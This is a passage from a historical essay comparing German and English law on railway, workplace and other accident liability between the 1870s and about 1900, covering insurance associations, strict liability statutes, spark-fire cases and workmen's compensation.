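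Suppose an accident at that firm costs the association 1,000 marks. The firm pays 100 marks, and the other members pay 900. A small firm with a thousandth of the total pays one mark.

Experience rating means setting an insurance premium by the past accident record of a firm or group. The German system set premiums by the group's record. Private insurers before 1884 had taken each firm's own record into account, so the new system was a step backwards in this respect.

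In Guinnane and Streb's simple model, a firm that bears all its accident costs spends money on safety until the last mark spent saves one mark in accident costs. If it shares the costs equally among a group of *n* firms, it gets back only 1/*n* of each mark it saves, so it stops spending much earlier. If its risk number is fixed whatever it does, it has no financial reason to spend anything.

The model overstates how much of the incentive to prevent accidents was lost in 1884, because it assumes the 1871 act made all firms strictly liable. Factories were liable only for proven fault, and the Düsseldorf report suggests they often paid little or nothing, so their incentive was already weaker than in the model.

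Other features weakened the tariff further. Associations revised their risk numbers only every three to five years, and the Imperial Insurance Office insisted that they use their accident records going back to the beginning. A firm that replaced dangerous machines in 1909 was still paying for accidents from the 1890s. But a firm could cut its contribution immediately by reducing its wage bill, which encouraged firms to replace workers with machines.

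Members could also treat each other unfairly. In 1906 the iron association of south-west Germany gave operators of steam rollers a risk number of 50, on a scale from 5 to 70. Their accident record justified about 15. When the association later proposed 23, they protested, but the other members outvoted them. The number came down to 16 only when the Imperial Insurance Office reduced it.

The act let associations charge an individual firm more or less than the rate for its class, but most hardly used this power. The board of the north-western iron and steel association said in 1914 that it did not want the power to grant discounts, because many firms would apply and discounts would only cause resentment.

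Fuchs judges the system much more favourably. He writes that contributions matched risk from the start and that, together with the safety rules and the associations' right to recover costs, they formed a complete system of prevention. But his article is about how the law was designed, so the associations' records count for more here. They show that contributions matched risk only roughly, and often not at the level of the firm.

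### What the regulator achieved

The Imperial Insurance Office pressed the associations to create more risk classes, so that each class contained fewer and more similar firms. In the smelting and rolling mill association this took more than a decade. The Office asked for 26 classes in the tariff for 1900, then offered to accept 13, and the association agreed to seven. It moved to 33 only in 1910, by which time its leaders were using the Office's arguments.

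The associations could also issue safety rules, send inspectors into factories and fine firms that broke the rules. Many of the rules were simple. In 1890 the regulator reported that 731 workers were injured by gear wheels, most of which had no cover, and another 269 by drive belts. The fines were small. In 1913 the average association collected about 6,000 marks in fines, or 51 marks per million marks of wages.

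To test whether either method worked, Guinnane and Streb collected yearly figures for all 68 associations from 1885 to 1914, or 1,943 observations. They also found records in the Berlin archives for 49 associations, showing the number of risk classes and the gap between the highest and lowest risk numbers. They compared each association with itself over time and removed the effect of changes that affected all associations in a given year.

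In these comparisons, associations that spent more on inspection had fewer fatal and fewer serious accidents. The number of risk classes made no clear difference. But an association may tighten its policy because accidents are rising, which would make the policy look less effective than it is.

To deal with this problem, Guinnane and Streb predicted each association's policy from the number of past accidents it was still paying for and the number of workers it insured, both in the previous tariff period. They estimated that a 10% increase in the number of classes reduced fatal accidents by 7.9% and serious ones by 12.2%. A 10% increase in spending on inspection reduced fatal accidents by 1.5% and serious ones by 1.8%.

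The effect of risk classes looks larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. Guinnane and Streb acknowledge that their two facts are probably poor predictors of the number of classes, though they predict inspection spending well. The method also assumes that the two facts have no other connection with later accidents, which is doubtful because many old claims may be a sign of dangers that remained. The firmest finding is therefore that the safety rules helped somewhat, though finer risk classes may have helped more.

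The rise in the total accident rate is also weaker evidence against compulsory insurance than it appears. The rate rose until 1907 and then fell. Fatal accidents fell slowly over the whole period, and serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. The increase came from minor accidents, such as bruises, which were not always recorded. Some of it may reflect safer machines, which can turn serious injuries into minor ones. Guinnane and Streb found that when serious accidents fell by 10%, minor ones rose by about 4.5%. The growth of dangerous industries explains little of the trend.

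In the 2015 journal version of their study, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives*, Guinnane and Streb blamed the associations more directly. Their 2012 summary had traced the failure to limit accident rates to incentives built into the law. The 2015 summary adds that the associations were at first unwilling to use the tools they had, and it describes the failure as initial. Guinnane and Streb still concluded that more consistent use of those tools would have reduced accidents earlier.

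The study cannot show whether insurance made German workplaces more or less dangerous than they would have been under the 1871 act. Every association worked under the same insurance act, so there are no uninsured firms to compare them with. Hertling's fear that insurance would weaken prevention was reasonable, at least for the early years, but nobody can say how much prevention the liability act would have achieved.

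### A statute for each new machine

Insurance took most workplace accidents out of liability law. Section 2 of the 1871 act is still in force in a later form, but Brüggemeier finds that it has little practical importance. For accidents outside the workplace, German legislators kept adding statutes as new machines appeared.

Germany had only about 25,000 cars and motorcycles when it first counted them in 1907. The car act of 1909 made a car's operator strictly liable for death, injury and property damage, but did not cover the car's own passengers. A driver who was not the operator was liable only for fault, which the law presumed after an accident. The aviation act came in 1922.

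Each act had its own rules, as Brüggemeier's account shows:

| | Railways (1871) | Cars (1909) | Aircraft (1922) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | not covered | covered | covered |
| How the defendant could escape liability | act of God or the victim's fault | an inevitable event, despite the greatest care | no such defence in the act |
| Ceiling on damages | no | yes | yes |
| Compulsory liability insurance | no | from 1939 | from the start |

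Some of these differences had a reason, such as the ceiling for cars, which was meant to keep insurance affordable. Others lasted a long time without much justification. Passengers who paid for a ride gained protection under the car act in stages, in 1939 and 1957, but those who rode for free gained it only in 2002. That year, victims also gained a general right to claim for pain and suffering under the strict liability statutes.

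Later statutes covered water pollution in 1957 and environmental damage from industrial plants in 1990.

German courts treated each strict liability statute as an exception to the general rule of fault and read it narrowly, so the gaps between statutes mattered. In 1912 the Imperial Court refused to apply the railway rule to aircraft, and people injured by aircraft did not get a strict liability rule for another ten years.

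Politicians tried to put strict liability into the Civil Code of 1900 and failed. Since the 1960s scholars have proposed one general clause for all dangerous activities, either alongside the special statutes or in place of them, but none has become law. Austrian courts have extended their strict liability statutes to similar cases, so a victim there does not always have to wait for the legislature to deal with a new machine.

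## England: passengers, bereaved families and neighbours of the railway

England never passed a railway liability act like Prussia's. Judges decided the claims of passengers and neighbours under the general law of contract and negligence. Parliament gave bereaved families a right to claim in 1846 and gave farmers a more limited one in 1905, but otherwise it mostly left compensation to the courts.

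### Reasonable care, but no guarantee

In *Readhead v. Midland Railway*, a carriage wheel broke because of a flaw that no inspection would have revealed. The injured passenger argued that the company had promised him a sound carriage. In 1869 an appeal court unanimously held that the company had promised only to take due care, "including in that term the use of skill and foresight", as the New York judgment in *McPadden v. The New York Cen. R.R. Co* summarised the ruling in 1871.

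The judges thought it unjust to read into a ticket a promise that nobody could keep. This argument is not very strong, because the law already made carriers of goods pay for damage however careful they had been. If the same wheel had wrecked a wagonload of cotton, the company would ordinarily have had to pay for it.

Passengers still did better than this rule suggests, because courts made negligence easier to prove after a crash. *Railway sparks* (Wilde, 2019), a history of English fire claims against railways, cites *Christie v. Griggs*, an 1809 case in which a stagecoach's axle snapped. The court treated the breakdown itself as evidence of negligence, so the coach owner had to explain it. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". A company could rebut this evidence by proving careful inspection.

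This help did not extend to accidents in which nothing had visibly gone wrong. In 1857 a hawker who could not read lost his claim because he could not point to any fact that suggested negligence. Looking for the toilet at Forest Hill station late in the evening, he had opened a door marked "Lamp-room", fallen down some steps and broken two ribs. Two of the judges held shares in the railway and took no part in the decision.

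### From deodands to family claims

Until 1846 the family of a passenger who died could claim nothing, because the right to sue ended with the victim's death. An inquest jury could, however, punish the owner of whatever had caused the death by declaring it a **deodand**, a gift to God. The owner then had to give up the object or its value to the Crown, or to a local lord who held the right. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a thirteenth-century London jury that valued a fatal stair at sixpence.

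Railways gave juries more expensive objects to value when they set deodands. In 1838 a locomotive exploded on the Liverpool and Manchester line, killing its driver and fireman, and the jury set a deodand of £20. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train hit a landslip at Sonning. The company had put the third-class carriages close to the engine, and the heavy goods wagons crushed them. Wilde counts eight deaths and Kirton-Darling counts nine. The jury imposed a deodand of £1,000.

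*The Times* reported that friends of the dead would get £100 each. The local lord of the manor replied that he was not sure the money would belong to him, and the company's accounts show no payment to him. The company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

The Court of Queen's Bench quashed several large deodands on technical grounds. One was for £2,000, against a company that had kept on an employee with a record of gross misconduct. The judges quashed it even though Thomas Wakley, a coroner and radical member of Parliament, had taken the Attorney General's advice on it.

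In 1846 Lord Campbell introduced two bills, one to abolish deodands and one to let bereaved families sue. He told the House of Lords that a passenger with a broken leg could claim, but if the negligence was worse and the passenger died, nobody could. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, also records his worry that a single railway company could muster 80 votes in the Commons. At the next stage he said that a company would regret breaking the Lord Chancellor's leg but would "not care one farthing" about killing him. Lord Denman, who had struck down an £800 deodand four years earlier, called the old law barbarous. According to Hansard, he also thought it was the only existing protection against reckless killing, which he saw as a strong reason to pass both bills.

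Both passed. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* received royal assent on 26 August, and deodands ended on 1 September. The new right had several limits:

- The family could claim only if the dead person could have claimed had he lived. It therefore had to prove negligence, and his own carelessness defeated the claim.
- Only spouses, parents, grandparents, children, grandchildren and step-relatives in the same line could benefit. A niece who depended entirely on her uncle got nothing.
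- The jury could award money for financial loss but not for grief.
- The family had to sue within twelve months, and the act did not apply in Scotland.

A crash at Hatfield in April 1860 shows what counted as financial loss. A cracked old rail that the company had turned over and reused broke, and the crash killed a landowner who had nine children and an income of almost £4,000 a year. The eldest son inherited most of the property, so he lost little financially. The eight younger children had £100 a year each, and their claim rested on what their father would otherwise have provided. By the same logic, the death of a small child who earned nothing might cost a company very little, so Campbell's reform only partly removed the incentive he had complained of.

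### What the companies paid, and what they wanted

The railways objected to the cost of both kinds of claim. In April 1870 a member of Parliament put their case with figures from a crash at New Cross, in London. According to Hansard, the passengers had paid £16 in fares, while the company had already paid £45,000 in compensation and faced claims of more than £100,000. The comparison is misleading, because a company could spread the cost of one crash over the fares of everyone who arrived safely. Still, total payments were large. *Railway Accidents and Losses*, a contemporary newspaper report on Papers Past, puts them at nearly £650,000 for 1875, an unusually heavy year, including payments for lost and damaged goods.

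Awards depended on the victim's income. Punch's *Life and Limb Valuation for Railways* (1858) complained that this gave companies a reason to protect rich travellers better than poor ones. The third-class carriages at Sonning suggest that the complaint had some merit.

The companies also alleged fraud, and said they paid claims they did not believe because losing a lawsuit meant paying both sides' costs. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1868* gave them some help, with sections on arbitration and on medical examination of claimants, but no ceiling on damages. In 1863 the Commons rejected a bill to limit payments under Campbell's act, according to Hansard. The Spectator's *Compensation for Railway Accidents* (1870) reported that a select committee had recommended some changes, but not everything the companies asked for. The government declined to legislate even on those. Members of Parliament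 travelled by train themselves, which may help explain why the railway vote was not enough to get the companies what they wanted.

### Sparks and the defence of statutory authority

Neighbours mostly complained about fire. In 1836 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel told a House of Lords committee that locomotives often set hay and corn stacks alight, and that companies found it worthwhile to pay the owners and "keep it quiet". The committee recommended a quick, cheap compensation procedure, partly to encourage companies to find a technical remedy, but Parliament did nothing. In 1842 Lord Howick asked for a clause making railways liable for fires, and William Gladstone, the minister in charge, refused to delay his railway bill for it.

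That left the courts, which already had a precedent in *R v. Pease* (1832). Engines on the Stockton and Darlington Railway had frightened horses on a nearby road, and the judges held that the company had committed no offence because an Act of Parliament expressly allowed it to use steam. They assumed that Parliament had accepted the unavoidable harm for the sake of having a railway. This reasoning became the defence of **statutory authority**, which covers only unavoidable harm, so a careless company remains liable.

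At first the defence did farmers little harm, because judges held railway companies to a high standard of care. In *Piggot v. Eastern Counties Railway* (1846), the judges treated a fire caused by sparks as strong evidence of negligence. The company lost because it had not fitted spark arresters, wire grids that catch hot cinders before they leave the chimney. In a case reported in 1859, another farmer recovered £137 5s for a field of oats on the evidence of a small boy.

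In *Vaughan v. Taff Vale Railway*, sparks destroyed eight acres of woodland although the company had taken every practicable precaution. The trial judge, Baron Bramwell, held the company liable, reasoning that if engines keep starting fires despite every precaution, running them is blameworthy. The Munich court reasoned similarly in 1861. Bramwell later wrote that railways ought to "pay their expenses", including the cost of a burned wood. In 1860 an appeal court reversed him, holding that a company owed nothing if Parliament had authorised its engines and it had taken every precaution.

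English law soon gained a general rule of strict liability, but it was of little use to the railway's neighbours. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a new reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine, though the reservoir's owner had not been careless. Justice Blackburn held that anyone who keeps on his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes does so "at his peril", and the House of Lords upheld him in 1868. The same year, in *Jones v. Festiniog Railway*, Blackburn applied the rule to sparks that had burned a haystack and the building around it. The company had no defence, because the act authorising its line did not mention locomotives. Nearly every other railway's act did authorise them, which gave those companies a defence.

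Owners of engines on ordinary roads had no such protection. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), Bramwell and his colleagues held the owner of a road locomotive strictly liable for fire damage. A farmer therefore had a better chance of compensation if the engine that burned his hay ran on a road rather than on rails.

Scholars have argued over who made this choice. Coase used the spark rule as evidence that government action can free a business from paying for harm. The legal historian Brian Simpson replied that judges had developed the defence and that Parliament had never consciously decided to spare the railways. Wilde agrees with Simpson about where the defence came from, but not about what Parliament did later.

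### What a careful railway had to fit

After *Vaughan*, liability for fires depended on the standard of care. In *Fremantle v. London and North Western Railway* (1861), the judge told the jury to weigh the risk of fire against the cost and trouble of the remedy. The jury found against the company, but the test favoured the railways in the long run because they could argue that a spark-catching grid choked the draught and weakened the engine, and could call the country's leading locomotive engineers to say so.

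In *Groom v. Great Western Railway* (1892), the company's witness said that cost was not the reason for leaving off spark arresters, since fitting them would add only £300 to a locomotive budget of £1.3 million. His figure seems to have left out maintenance and extra fuel. The judge made clear which side's experts he preferred, and the jury took ten minutes to reject a claim of £1,164.

A year later the House of Lords held that a company had to use the "best practicable means" of preventing sparks. It accepted that a new kind of blast-pipe was enough, although the company had never tested the pipe together with an arrester. Wilde sees this as a trap for claimants, who had to prove that the two devices would work together when only the companies could run the trials and lost nothing by not running them.

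The law could even penalise a company for trying to prevent fires. In an earlier case over a burned barley field in Suffolk, the engine's spark arrester was so badly fitted that two witnesses could shake hands through a gap. The farmer won £200, and Wilde thinks the company might have been better off with no arrester at all.

Results remained hard to predict. In 1900 a jury held the Great Western liable for not fitting an extended smokebox, a device that reduced sparks. In 1901 the same barrister made the same argument against a different company, and another jury rejected it.

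Wilde argues that strict liability would have pushed the railways towards better equipment. He points to France, where companies had to pay even if they had taken precautions, and ran fast trains with spark arresters. The comparison supports him only in part, because American and Australian courts, like English ones, required negligence, yet generally treated an arrester as the minimum a careful railway would fit. Dry land, and in America wood fuel, made fires more dangerous there. A strict standard of care could therefore achieve much of what strict liability would have done, but English courts relaxed theirs.

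### The Railway Fires Act 1905

By the end of the century farmers had organised. The Bedfordshire Chamber of Agriculture collected reports of burned crops, trees and hedges, and found that railways usually ignored requests for payment, while insurers excluded crops within 100 yards of the line. Arthur Jeffreys, a landowner and member of Parliament, introduced a compensation bill in 1900. It failed that year and again in 1901, and a 1902 version made no progress.

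Opponents said the railways had already paid for such damage when they bought the land. Supporters answered that many farmers were tenants who had received none of that money, and that traffic had grown since. In 1905 the government backed the bill but signalled that it expected major changes. Sir Frederick Banbury, chairman of the Great Northern Railway, took a leading part in the committee that made them.

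The resulting act made railways strictly liable for burned crops, up to £100. The farmer had to give notice within seven days and details of his loss within fourteen. The act did not cover buildings or crops already stacked. It also let companies enter his land to clear vegetation and dig firebreaks. Anyone with a larger loss could collect up to the limit but had to prove negligence for the rest. Parliament raised the limit to £200 in 1923 and left it there until 1981.

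Wilde concludes that Parliament deliberately favoured the railways. That is a fair reading of the committee's changes, but even the weakened act gave farmers more than the courts did. He finds no sign that the act made companies try harder to prevent sparks, which is unsurprising because it made them liable for no more than £100 per fire.

### The village derailment in England

Put the invented derailment in England in 1870, with the cause still unknown.

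The passenger with the broken leg will probably win, because trains do not normally leave the rails and the company cannot explain why this one did. If the company can prove a hidden flaw that no inspection would have found, he loses, whereas the Prussian railway would have had to pay. If he dies, his widow can claim the income she has lost, though in 1845 she could only have hoped for a share of a deodand.

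The pedestrian has no contract, but she can probably rely on the same inference, because an engine sliding across a road also needs to be explained. Her claim would fail if her own carelessness contributed to the injury.

The derailment does not help the farmer, because ordinary sparks burned his wheat. He has to show that the engine lacked something a careful company would have fitted. In 1870 a jury might have decided either way, but by 1895 he would almost certainly have lost. Under the 1905 act he could collect up to £100 without proving fault, provided the wheat was still standing and he wrote to the company within a week.

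The brakeman, as an employee, faced defences that none of these three had to overcome.

### Safety through inspection

Parliament dealt with crashes mainly through the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce. From 1840 the Board inspected new lines and collected accident returns. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reprints the Board's report of February 1842, which counted 22 deaths in accidents of a public nature in the last five months of 1840 and 24 in the whole of 1841. Trains ran into others ahead of them on the same line 17 times in the eight months to April 1841, and five times in the next nine months. The Board credited the fall largely to its inspector's advice on fixed signals, better tail lamps and proper timetables. That is plausible, but the numbers are small and the Board was judging its own work.

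The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 divided the casualties in Great Britain and Ireland as follows:

| | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 27 | 298 |
| Workers, including contractors' workers | 142 | 80 |
| Other people | 112 | 16 |

Railway work is unlikely to have killed more people than it injured, so companies probably left out many injured workers. For the same reason, the much higher totals of the 1870s do not reliably show that the railways had become that much more dangerous.

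Inspectors could recommend equipment but could not make companies buy it. In 1861 a member of Parliament complained that companies had not adopted precautions recommended by the highest authorities, according to Hansard. Another told the Commons in 1869 that four years of accidents had included 246 collisions, which accounted for more than three quarters of the dead and injured in his figures (2,549 of 3,293, according to Hansard). The block system could prevent many collisions by keeping a train out of a section of track until the one ahead had left it.

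According to Hansard, the minister who declined to reform compensation said in February 1871 that he was considering accident inquiries instead. The Regulation of Railways Act of that year strengthened the inspectors' power to investigate crashes and the companies' duty to report them, but companies still decided whether to follow the inspectors' advice.

That changed after a disaster near Armagh, in Ireland, on 12 June 1889. A crowded excursion train stalled on a hill, and the crew uncoupled the rear carriages to take the front part on first. The brakes did not hold the rear carriages once they were cut off from the engine, and they rolled back down the hill into the train behind. About 80 people died. That summer Parliament passed an act that let the Board of Trade order companies to use the block system and fit passenger trains with continuous brakes, which work on every carriage and come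 on by themselves if the train breaks apart.

The figures from before and after the 1889 act are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament quoted returns in February 1865 showing that 14 passengers had died in a year, about one for every 15.7 million carried. In 1901 no passenger in the United Kingdom died in a train accident. But single years vary a lot, and many companies had installed block signals and better brakes before 1889. Companies also had compensation bills to avoid, so the effect of the act cannot be separated from the effect of liability.

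The inspectors did not treat sparks as part of their job. In 1906 a spark set fire to a Mrs Neale's light summer dress while she waited on a station platform, and she died. The coroner said it was surely not beyond science to find a remedy.

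## England: injured workers from 1837 to 1897

English judges made it easier for injured passengers to prove negligence, but over the same decades they left injured workers with almost no legal remedy. The first of the decisions against workers did not involve railways or machines.

On 30 May 1835 Thomas Fowler, a butcher in Market Deeping, sent two of his men off with a van of mutton. The driver protested that the load was dangerous, and Fowler called him a damned fool. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, reconstructs the accident from local newspapers. The front axle gave way just south of Peterborough, and about four hundredweight of meat fell on the second man, Charles Priestley, breaking his thigh. He spent nineteen weeks at an inn, at a cost of £50, and a jury awarded him £100.

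In 1837 the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. The lawyers could find no earlier case of a servant suing his master for an injury, so Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, asked what would follow if Priestley won.

### The judges' reasons

The report of *Priestley v Fowler* in the Court of Exchequer shows that Abinger mainly feared a flood of claims. He reasoned that if a master were liable for an overloaded van, a footman could sue him over a drunken coachman, and any servant could sue over a damp bed. He also thought that a servant usually knew the dangers as well as his master did and could refuse the work. Finally, he thought the prospect of damages would make servants less careful to guard against each other's mistakes.

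Stein traces common employment to *Hutchinson v. York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850) because nobody had blamed a fellow worker for Priestley's accident. Joseph Hutchinson, a railway worker, was travelling on company business when two of the company's trains collided and killed him. His widow sued under the Fatal Accidents Act and lost. Baron Alderson held that a worker, by taking a job, agreed to bear its ordinary risks, including the carelessness of fellow workers. The company would have been liable only if it had hired incompetent staff.

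Munsell (2025), in *Bad Precedent*, a history of the doctrine, still blames Abinger, noting that the same court relied on *Priestley* in a companion case about a fallen scaffold. The two accounts are largely compatible, since Abinger supplied most of the reasoning and the court of 1850 turned it into a rule.

Judges later added an argument about pay. In *Morgan v The Vale Of Neath Railway Company* (1865), the court held that anyone whose railway job brought him into contact with the traffic ran the risk of injury by careless traffic staff, and that his wages reflected that risk. It did not matter that the injured man and the traffic staff did very different work.

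### The brakeman and the signalman

These reasons fit railway work in England as badly as they did in Farwell's case in Massachusetts. Priestley had heard the driver's warning, but a brakeman on a night train learned of a wrong signal only when the train hit something. He could refuse to work for railways, but he could not refuse the one dangerous shift, because it looked like all the others. The company chose the signalman, and only it could dismiss him.

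The fear of endless claims is also unconvincing, because employers already had to compensate passengers and other strangers harmed by careless staff.

The argument about wages is harder to dismiss, because if dangerous jobs pay more, damages would compensate the worker twice. But Lord Selborne, the Lord Chancellor, said in 1880 that wages simply followed supply and demand. Even if brakemen earned extra for danger, the extra pay gave a company little reason to hire better signalmen unless workers could tell careful railways from careless ones.

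C. P. Ilbert, a barrister who had reviewed the law for the Board of Trade, told a parliamentary committee in 1876 that the exception made sense only where the injured worker controlled the careless one. On a railway the reverse was closer to the truth, because signalmen controlled when trains moved.

Scholars disagree about why the judges adopted such a poorly fitting rule. Stein's *Victorian Tort Liability for Workplace Injuries* (2008) credits political economy, the period's theory of free markets and free bargaining. Munsell points to Abinger's devotion to property and the aristocracy. That may explain the 1837 decision, but Abinger died in 1844, and other judges developed most of the doctrine.

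The courts applied the fellow-worker rule broadly. Lambiotte's *The Human Element* (1983) shows that they treated a ship's captain and his crew as fellow workers, for example, and a station guard and a man laying track. In 1858 the House of Lords imposed the rule on Scotland, where judges had let workers claim. In 1868 it held that even a manager was a fellow worker of the men he managed. A railway company acts only through its employees, so hardly anyone was left whose carelessness counted as the company's own. Workers could still win mainly by relying on the employer's duty to take care that machinery was safe, which helped a mill worker win in 1862 after his manager had neglected a broken guard.

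### The Employers' Liability Act 1880

Alexander Macdonald, a miners' leader who entered Parliament in 1874, introduced a bill in 1876 to abolish common employment. He wanted workers to have the same right to sue as everyone else. The government referred the question to a committee, and nothing passed until the Liberals won the election of 1880.

The Employers' Liability Act of that year was a compromise. It took away the defence of common employment in five situations, where the injury resulted from:

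- a defect in the works or machinery that the employer, or someone he had put in charge of them, had carelessly failed to find or repair;
- the carelessness of a supervisor;
- the carelessness of someone whose orders the worker had to follow;
- faulty company rules or instructions;
- the carelessness of anyone in charge of signals, points, a locomotive or a train on a railway.

The last clause applied only to railways. It let the brakeman claim for a signalman's mistake, although neither man was the other's superior. The judges had refused Hutchinson's widow a claim of this kind. A shunter hurt by another shunter still had no claim unless one of the other clauses applied.

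The worker still had to prove carelessness, and his own carelessness still defeated the claim. Assumption of risk also survived, but the House of Lords narrowed it in *Smith v Baker* (1891), where a worker was hit by a rock that his employer was moving overhead. As *Is the Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 Fit for Purpose?* explains, the judges distinguished between knowing about a danger and agreeing to bear it.

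The act capped damages at three years' earnings of a worker in the same grade and district. The worker normally had to notify the employer within six weeks and sue within six months. If he died, his family normally had twelve months to sue.

Few cases reached court. *The Employers' Liability Problem*, a pamphlet the socialist Fabian Society wrote shortly before the 1897 act, reprints the official returns for England and Wales. In 1894 the county courts tried 230 cases and awarded £11,343, about a third of what the workers had claimed. The awards listed for 1881 to 1894 total about £108,000. The railways had paid six times as much to passengers and freight customers in 1875 alone.

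That comparison makes the act look weaker than it was, because the railway total included settlements and the court returns did not. The Fabian Society thought the act was valuable mainly for the settlements it encouraged. But its figures from one insurer show that of every 100 accidents employers reported, only 24 led to a claim, about 12 to a payment and three to a court case. Workers feared for their jobs, witnesses were even harder to find, and legal costs often used up most of an award.

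### Signing away the act

Employers also found they could avoid the act more simply, by requiring workers to give up their rights under it. Soon after the act passed, coal owners in Lancashire made this a condition of employment for miners. The demand contributed to a strike of about 60,000 men, and a miners' agent estimated that nearly half of them eventually accepted the terms.

The courts upheld such agreements in *Griffiths v Earl of Dudley* (1882). Griffiths, a miner, was riding a hoist out of a pit where he had set an explosive charge. The hoist stopped short of the top, and he jumped for the edge and fell to his death. The county court awarded his widow £150, the full three years' wages. She lost on appeal because her husband had signed conditions that excluded the act, and her claim depended on his. Prussia had banned this kind of waiver on its railways thirteen years earlier.

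Men who contracted out of the act often got a relief fund in exchange. According to the miners' agent, the colliery owners paid in about a fifth as much as the men did, whereas the London and North Western Railway paid five-sixths as much. At one Wigan colliery, the owner added 25 per cent to the men's contributions if they contracted out and 10 per cent if they did not. The agent thought most miners would have been satisfied with such a choice. In 1886 a parliamentary committee split evenly on whether to ban contracting out, and the chairman's vote defeated the ban.

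### Full liability or certain payment

In the 1890s the unions and most Liberals wanted to complete the reform begun by the 1880 act. They proposed to abolish common employment, remove the cap on damages and ban contracting out, so that an employer who neglected safety would be liable for full compensation.

In 1892 Joseph Chamberlain, a former radical Liberal who had left his party over Irish self-government, proposed instead that every injured worker receive a limited payment regardless of fault, as in Germany since 1884. Employers would treat the payments as a cost of production. He argued that accidents were expensive enough in other ways to keep employers careful.

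Union leaders rejected the idea. Thomas Burt, a miners' leader and member of Parliament, said workers did not want a scheme that relieved employers of their legal duty. Keir Hardie, a socialist member, expected employers to recover the cost by cutting wages.

The Home Secretary, H. H. Asquith, introduced a bill in 1893 that largely followed the unions' programme. Chamberlain proposed an amendment to compensate workers for all accidents, then withdrew it. The House of Lords added a clause that allowed contracting out where two-thirds of a firm's workers voted for it. Lord Dudley, whose family had won the Griffiths case, sponsored the clause. The Liberals would not accept it, and the bill failed in February 1894.

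Munsell concludes that the unions mainly wanted equality before the law, although historians have usually described their aim as safety. Munsell counted the reasons that speakers gave in the reports of the Trades Union Congress, the unions' national body. Before 1880, safety made up only 17 per cent of these reasons, while the right to seek compensation and equal treatment with the public together made up 68 per cent. Safety rose to 40 per cent in the report for 1880, when employers were starting to promote insurance as an alternative. The count supports Munsell's conclusion for the early years, but by the 1890s the two aims are hard to separate. In 1896 the Congress's president asked for a worker to be "placed on the same footing as the ordinary citizen" and for employers to be liable whenever they had not taken every possible precaution.

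Under the unions' plan, employers would have lost their defences, but injured workers would still have had to prove fault. The Fabian Society cites a German inquiry into 15,970 industrial accidents in 1887, which attributed about 20 per cent to the employer, about 26 per cent to the worker and about 47 per cent to nobody. These figures are more credible than most of the period's claims about blame, because German insurance already paid regardless of fault. The unions' plan would therefore have left most injured workers without compensation.

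Chamberlain won because the Conservatives and his own party, the Liberal Unionists, took a majority of 152 in 1895, and Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, left the subject to him. Munsell thinks that industrialists accepted a tolerable cost because they feared a worse law later. Mallalieu (1950), in *Joseph Chamberlain and Workmen's Compensation*, notes that the reform still astonished contemporaries because it heavily burdened interests that were powerful in the governing parties.

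### The Workmen's Compensation Act 1897

The new act covered railways, factories, mines, quarries and engineering works, as well as building sites over 30 feet high that used scaffolding or powered machinery. It left out farm workers until 1900, and seamen, domestic servants and many others until 1906.

A worker had to show only that an accident had arisen out of and in the course of his job. Ordinary carelessness no longer mattered, but he lost the payment if the employer proved that the injury was due to the worker's "serious and wilful misconduct".

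If a brakeman who earned 24 shillings a week lost an arm and could not work, he received up to half his earnings, or 12 shillings a week, from the third week. After ten weeks off work, he would have received at most £4 16s, compared with £12 in lost wages. If he died, his widow and children received a lump sum of three years' earnings, or £187 4s, provided they had depended wholly on him.

The act also capped the weekly payment at £1 and limited the lump sum for a family that had depended wholly on the dead man to between £150 and £300. The minimum helped the families of the lowest-paid men, and the maximums reduced payments for the best-paid.

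The brakeman in the hypothetical derailment, where nobody knows the cause, would have lost his claim under the 1880 act because he could not prove that a signalman or switchman had been careless. Under the 1897 act, he would not have had to prove what caused the derailment.

A worker could choose to sue if the employer was legally at fault, but he could not collect twice. If he sued and lost, the court could award the fixed compensation and deduct the costs of the failed case. This made suing less risky than it had been in 1880, but a worker injured by an ordinary fellow worker still had no claim to bring against his employer in court. Asquith tried to use the bill to abolish common employment but failed, and Parliament did not abolish it until 1948.

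Contracting out also survived in a much weaker form. An employer could substitute his own scheme only if the Registrar of Friendly Societies, who supervised mutual funds, certified that it was at least as favourable to the workers overall. Unlike Germany, Britain did not require employers to insure, so workers at a small firm that went bankrupt could still lose compensation.

### Deaths on the railways and the act of 1900

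Opponents of contracting out often compared the London and North Western railway, which made its workers give up their rights under the 1880 act, with the Midland, which did not. Worker deaths on the London and North Western fell from 101 in 1877 to 41 in the mid-1890s, while those on the Midland fell from 72 to 48. By then the London and North Western was reporting 607 injuries a year and the Midland only 89, almost certainly because the Midland left out minor ones. The Fabian Society compared deaths instead. It found that the London and North Western had had the lower death rate since 1890, and concluded that contracting out made little difference to safety. Two companies are a small sample, but the figures do not support the claim that liability under the 1880 act made railways safer.

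The 1897 act was not mainly a safety measure either, and Chamberlain admitted he did not expect it to prevent many accidents. Munsell mentions a later study according to which the injury statistics after 1897 vindicated the unions. Such figures need caution, because workers had a new reason to report injuries once they could be paid for them.

Parliament dealt with the dangers of railway work separately, in the Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900, which let the Board of Trade make safety rules for the companies. The subjects listed in the Act included brake levers on both sides of wagons, power brakes on engines, lighting in busy sidings and protection for men repairing the track. Many of these dangers came from everyday work in yards and on the line, which the Board's earlier powers over signals and passenger brakes had hardly touched.

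## The United States: court-made defences, railway statutes and workers' compensation

Nicholas Farwell drove engines on the Boston and Worcester Rail Road for two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. On 30 October 1837 his train derailed at a wrongly set switch in Newton, Massachusetts, and a wheel crushed his right hand. He sued the company over the mistake of its switchman, Whitcomb. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected his claim in 1842, five years after English judges had rejected the claim of the butcher's servant.

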